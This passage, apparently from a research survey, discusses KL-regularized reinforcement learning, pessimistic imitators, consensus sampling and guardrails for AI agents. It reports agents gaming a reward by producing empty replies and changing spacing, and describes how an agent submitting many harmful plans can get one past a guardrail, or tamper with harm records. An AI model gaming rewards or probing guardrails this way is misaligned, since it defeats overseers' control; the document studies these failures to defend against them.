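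The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token. Once an agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to restrain it, but a penalty large enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

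The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. Mixtral then wrote empty replies for the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many fit into a 256-token conversation, and their rewards add up. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough nats to change the spacing and were only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

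As in the proof, most of the cost came at the start. Once a transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral gave a high probability to more of them, so staying silent cost very little. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
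| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

Doubling a conversation's length while keeping the total divergence budget fixed halves the divergence allowed per token. Yet after further training on longer conversations, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to pay attention to total divergence rather than the average per token.

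They also argue that the agents moved further from people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations, and Mixtral's training data may also include transcripts with missing lines.

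The experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that a small KL budget can be enough to turn a rare, simple behavior of the imitator into the agent's usual behavior. They acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the failure described in the theorem. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than being the best policy for this reward. In addition, the agents fell silent without waiting for a new event.

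The published version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty, although some developers dropped it that year. Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the limit on how far the model can move from the base policy.

### The pessimistic imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The cautious imitator ranks its models of a person by their current weight, meaning how much credence it gives each one. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities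 usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

Suppose that three models of the sales manager are equally plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a discount | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Print a brochure | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33.3% | 30% |
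| Commit fraud | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Ask the manager | | | | | 10% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more than its true probability. Lowering the probabilities in the denominator of the KL formula can only increase the divergence. Therefore

D(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ D(agent ‖ trusted people)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is thus also within 10 nats of the people. With any finite budget, the agent never does anything they would never do. The correct model stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. This bound is 99% if w is 1% and α is 0.01%.

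Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) inspired the use of the minimum. The paper describes a reinforcement learner that is pessimistic about the world instead of about a person. They argue informally that such an agent should modestly outperform its human mentor, whereas an imitator only tries to match the mentor.

### What the guarantee costs

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the pessimistic imitator on a toy problem. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if it becomes clear that the choices don't match their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

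What they could prove is much weaker. Their theorem adds up the cube of the probability of asking over all time steps, and shows that the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this limit is finite, the imitator's questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the limit is nearly 5 × 10¹⁵, so the imitator could ask at every step for quadrillions of steps without exceeding it.

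The guarantee also requires the correct model to be among those the imitator considers, and no program is likely to match a real person exactly. Designers have to set α well below the correct model's starting weight, which they don't know. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask more questions.

For a language model, even rare disagreement would lead to many questions. If the plausible models leave 1% of the probability for asking at each token, a 1,000-token answer requires ten questions on average and has about a 0.004% chance of finishing without any. An agent trained against this imitator may also have no action available within its KL budget, so designers have to let it stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from such an agent, but not the best a superhuman system could achieve.

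*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. The number of questions it asks and the total reward it loses both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. This is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't provide the inequality that the KL guarantee needs.

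In 2024, nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward this, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. An ensemble might not cover them, because models trained on the same text could easily share a mistake.

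### Sampling where several models agree

The closest practical relative may be a method from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, who developed it for a different purpose. They want to combine several models when some may be unsafe and nobody knows which. The method picks a model at random, draws an output from it and calculates the probability that every model gives that output. It accepts the output with probability

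(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

where s is the number of models that the designers assume are safe. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If their probabilities for an output are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the method accepts it 75% of the time. If one model is a thousand times as likely as each of the others to produce it, the method accepts it 0.3% of the time. With s = 1 and a single round, every output gets the lowest probability any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, applied to whole outputs and a fixed list of models.

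Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling's risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. As with the ratio bound, nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. They tested the method on images from three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would produce an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did so in 30 trials, and it gave no answer 37% of the time with one round but never with four. The test was easy because the unsafe source put all its probability on a single image that the others were extremely unlikely to produce.

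The main difficulty is that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long outputs, because there are many ways to write the same answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when answers are tightly constrained, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

### Using plausible theories to block harmful actions

Designers can also use a set of plausible theories to check an agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) select theories by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, but take the highest probability of harm under any of them. A guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

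Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten slot machines, which explode if they pay out too much. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. They add that the set of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the average.

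The cautious approach has a clearer advantage when data can't separate two theories. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. They agree as long as the records are accurate, just as the paired programs in Cohen and colleagues' proof agree until E. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories until the first recording failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

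### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues object to imitation itself. People have goals and sometimes deceive each other, so a model that imitates them may do the same. They propose a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain its data, including what people do, and uses them to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, rather than how likely someone is to make it. People could use it for research or as a guardrail for AI agents.

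*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version. Before training, a program rewrites most statements in the data as records of who said what, so "X" becomes "this author claimed X on this date". Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations stay as facts. The predictor then estimates the probability that X is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

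Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its predictions. This offers a new way to handle self-fulfilling forecasts. In the stock market example, the predictor could forecast a 10% or a 95% chance of a crash, and either forecast would be accurate if published. The predictor would estimate the consequences of publishing each, and separate code that people can audit would choose between them.

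The safety argument is a ratio bound over predictors instead of actions. Bengio and colleagues start from the random distribution of predictors before training and group them by how well they fit the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

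If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors for their consequences. They support both claims with plausibility arguments rather than measurements of a real system.

The bound also defines danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior, meaning the credences that follow from the prior and the data. If the posterior underestimates a hazard, a predictor that matches it perfectly will too. The bound does not address Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's prior, in which simulated agents influence the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior and dataset, and leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

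They also don't cover the safety of agents built around the predictor. If an agent searches for plans that a guardrail will approve, it selects for the guardrail's mistakes as well as for safe plans. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.
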